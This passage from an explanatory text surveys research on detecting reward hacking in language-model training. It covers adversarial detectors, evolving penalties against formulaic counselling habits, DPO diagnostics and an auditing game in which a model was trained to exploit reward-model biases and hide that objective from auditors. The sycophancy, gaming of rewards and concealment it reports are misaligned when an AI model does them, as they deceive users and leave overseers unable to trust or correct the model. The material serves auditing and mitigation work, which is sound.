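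Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, searched through full-length replies by training an adversary, a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while evading a detector. The detector learns to use the reward model's internal activations to tell the adversary's replies from those that human raters preferred. As the adversary finds new ways to evade it, the detector trains on those too.

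Beigi and colleagues then trained an ordinary policy with PPO, multiplying each reward by a power of the detector's confidence that the reply was genuine. With an exponent of 2, a reply with 90% confidence keeps 81% of its reward and one with 20% confidence keeps 4%. Rewards have to be positive for this to work, because shrinking a negative reward towards zero would help the reply. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

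| | Supervised | Ordinary PPO | PPO with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Average length in the length test (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 157 |

Ordinary PPO roughly doubled sycophancy and more than doubled response length relative to the supervised baseline. The detector prevented most of both increases with almost no loss of helpfulness.

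In another experiment, training an adversary only to exploit coding tests also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. A reward gap measured on the sycophancy test's prompts couldn't have predicted this increase, because training had not rewarded any replies to those prompts.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can miss faults that come from the preference data. Its examples of genuine replies are ones that raters preferred, so it could learn to treat a habit the raters liked as genuine. The researchers reduce this risk by checking the examples against measures such as accuracy, but no comparable measure exists for whether a question was worth asking. The detector also needs the reward model's activations, which outsiders rarely have. The study tested only sycophancy, length and cheating on coding tasks, all well-known problems, so it is unclear how well an adversary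 would uncover an unfamiliar habit.

### When a reward model favours too many questions

A reward model can also lead a policy to ask too many questions. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, to write counselling replies. Their reward model learned from comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations.

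One experiment tested a method for detecting and penalising bad habits during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent replies with their scores and looked for undesirable habits in the replies that training was reinforcing. It could add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checked every new reply against the list, and each match lowered the reply's reward by 0.5.

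At step 37, the second model added a penalty for "stacked multi-part questions", meaning two or more questions in one turn. It later added another for offering the client a choice between two directions. When a client said that all they could do about stress was pray, the policies trained with and without penalties each asked a single question. The policy trained without penalties asked whether the client wanted to talk about anything else or would rather keep going. The policy trained with penalties followed up on what the client had said by asking what they were praying about for their grandfather.

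The second model found 20 habits over 200 steps. By then, more than 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start. This policy's reward kept rising, but its score on simulated counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.39. The policy trained with penalties scored 3.84 near the end, and two other judge models also favoured it.

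This is good evidence that a reward model based on experts' preferences can still teach formulaic conversation, but weaker evidence about stacked questions in particular. The second model's instructions named stacked questions as a typical bad habit, which may have led it to look for them. Baldo and colleagues also don't report how often human counsellors stack questions.

Some of the other penalties are debatable. One penalises replies that restate the client's words for three or more sentences before asking a question, although reflecting a client's words back is part of good listening. The original reward came from psychologists, but language models wrote the penalties and judged the results. Baldo and colleagues report no test in which psychologists compared the two policies' replies. Such a test would show whether the penalties removed real faults or replaced the psychologists' preferences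 with a language model's.

The study also shows why one audit before training isn't enough. Replies that began with "Okay" were almost absent at first, so an auditor had little reason to test for them, but without penalties they rose to about 60%. Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which replies with the penalised habits lost. The model's accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and a policy trained on it still got worse as its reward rose, mostly through different habits. Developers therefore need to repeat the reward-gap test on the policy's latest replies and keep looking for new habits.

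### Auditing the finished model

In 2025, OpenAI promised release checks for sycophancy, a known habit. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that Anthropic ran the same year to find out whether researchers could uncover an unknown habit.

Researchers trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that only the documents had described. They also trained it not to reveal its objective.

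Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, studied the model's internal activations and tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

Outsiders who audit a commercial assistant are usually in the fourth team's position. The game may have been easier for the other three teams than a real audit, because the training data contained documents that described the biases outright. Ordinary preference data contain only the choices that result from a bias.

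### When DPO leaves no separate reward model

With DPO, a developer can begin with the comparisons. The most useful pairs are the ones where only one reply has the habit. Suppose only one reply asks a clarifying question in each of 2,000 pairs, and that reply wins 860 times, or 43%. If the resulting log-odds of −0.28 corresponded to a constant difference in reward, a 12% rate of asking would fall to 9.3% at β = 1 and 3.2% at β = 5. The developer should count ambiguous and clear requests separately, since replies that ask a question should win more often on ambiguous ones.

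Another option is to fit a reward model to the same comparisons, solely as a diagnostic, and run the full procedure on it. This allows best-of-N tests before any policy training. But the diagnostic model may not learn the same shortcuts as the DPO policy, so finding no bias in it is reassuring only if the comparisons also show none.

After a short trial run, the policy's implicit reward is a more direct test. If replies with a question have become 20% less likely and direct answers 2% more likely than under the starting model, the reward gap between the two at β = 1 is log(0.80/1.02), or about −0.24. Zang and colleagues include DPO's implicit rewards among the reward models they consider, so their statistical test could show whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce.

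The developer should also sample new replies from the trial policy and count the questions. The implicit reward measures how training has changed the probabilities of the test replies, which other models may have written. A habit could spread through the policy's own replies without appearing in the test replies.

### Habits that develop over a conversation

Some habits are harmless in a single reply but become irritating when repeated. Opening one reply with "Okay" is unremarkable, and a user may welcome one clarifying question but not a fourth in a row. A test that scores single replies can't detect this repetition unless the prompts include the earlier turns.

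Baldo and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on longer exchanges. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client. The reward model scored each reply in the context of the conversation so far, and could therefore have penalised repetition. Without penalties, however, the policy's reward still rose while its counselling score fell, and the second model again detected stacked questions.

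A developer can test whether a reward model takes earlier turns into account by giving it the same clarifying question after different histories, in which the assistant has asked zero, one or three questions. The score should fall as unnecessary questions accumulate. If it stays the same, the reward model is probably scoring the latest reply almost in isolation.

Averaging the scores of successive replies may not remove a bias against asking questions either. In another invented case, one assistant asks a question (scored 1.2) and then answers correctly (2.5). A second assistant guesses wrongly (1.8) and corrects itself after the user complains (2.3). The second conversation gets the higher average, 2.05 against 1.85, even though the user had to correct the assistant. To find such a bias, the developer has to compare scores for whole conversations and check whether the one that served the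 user better scores higher.
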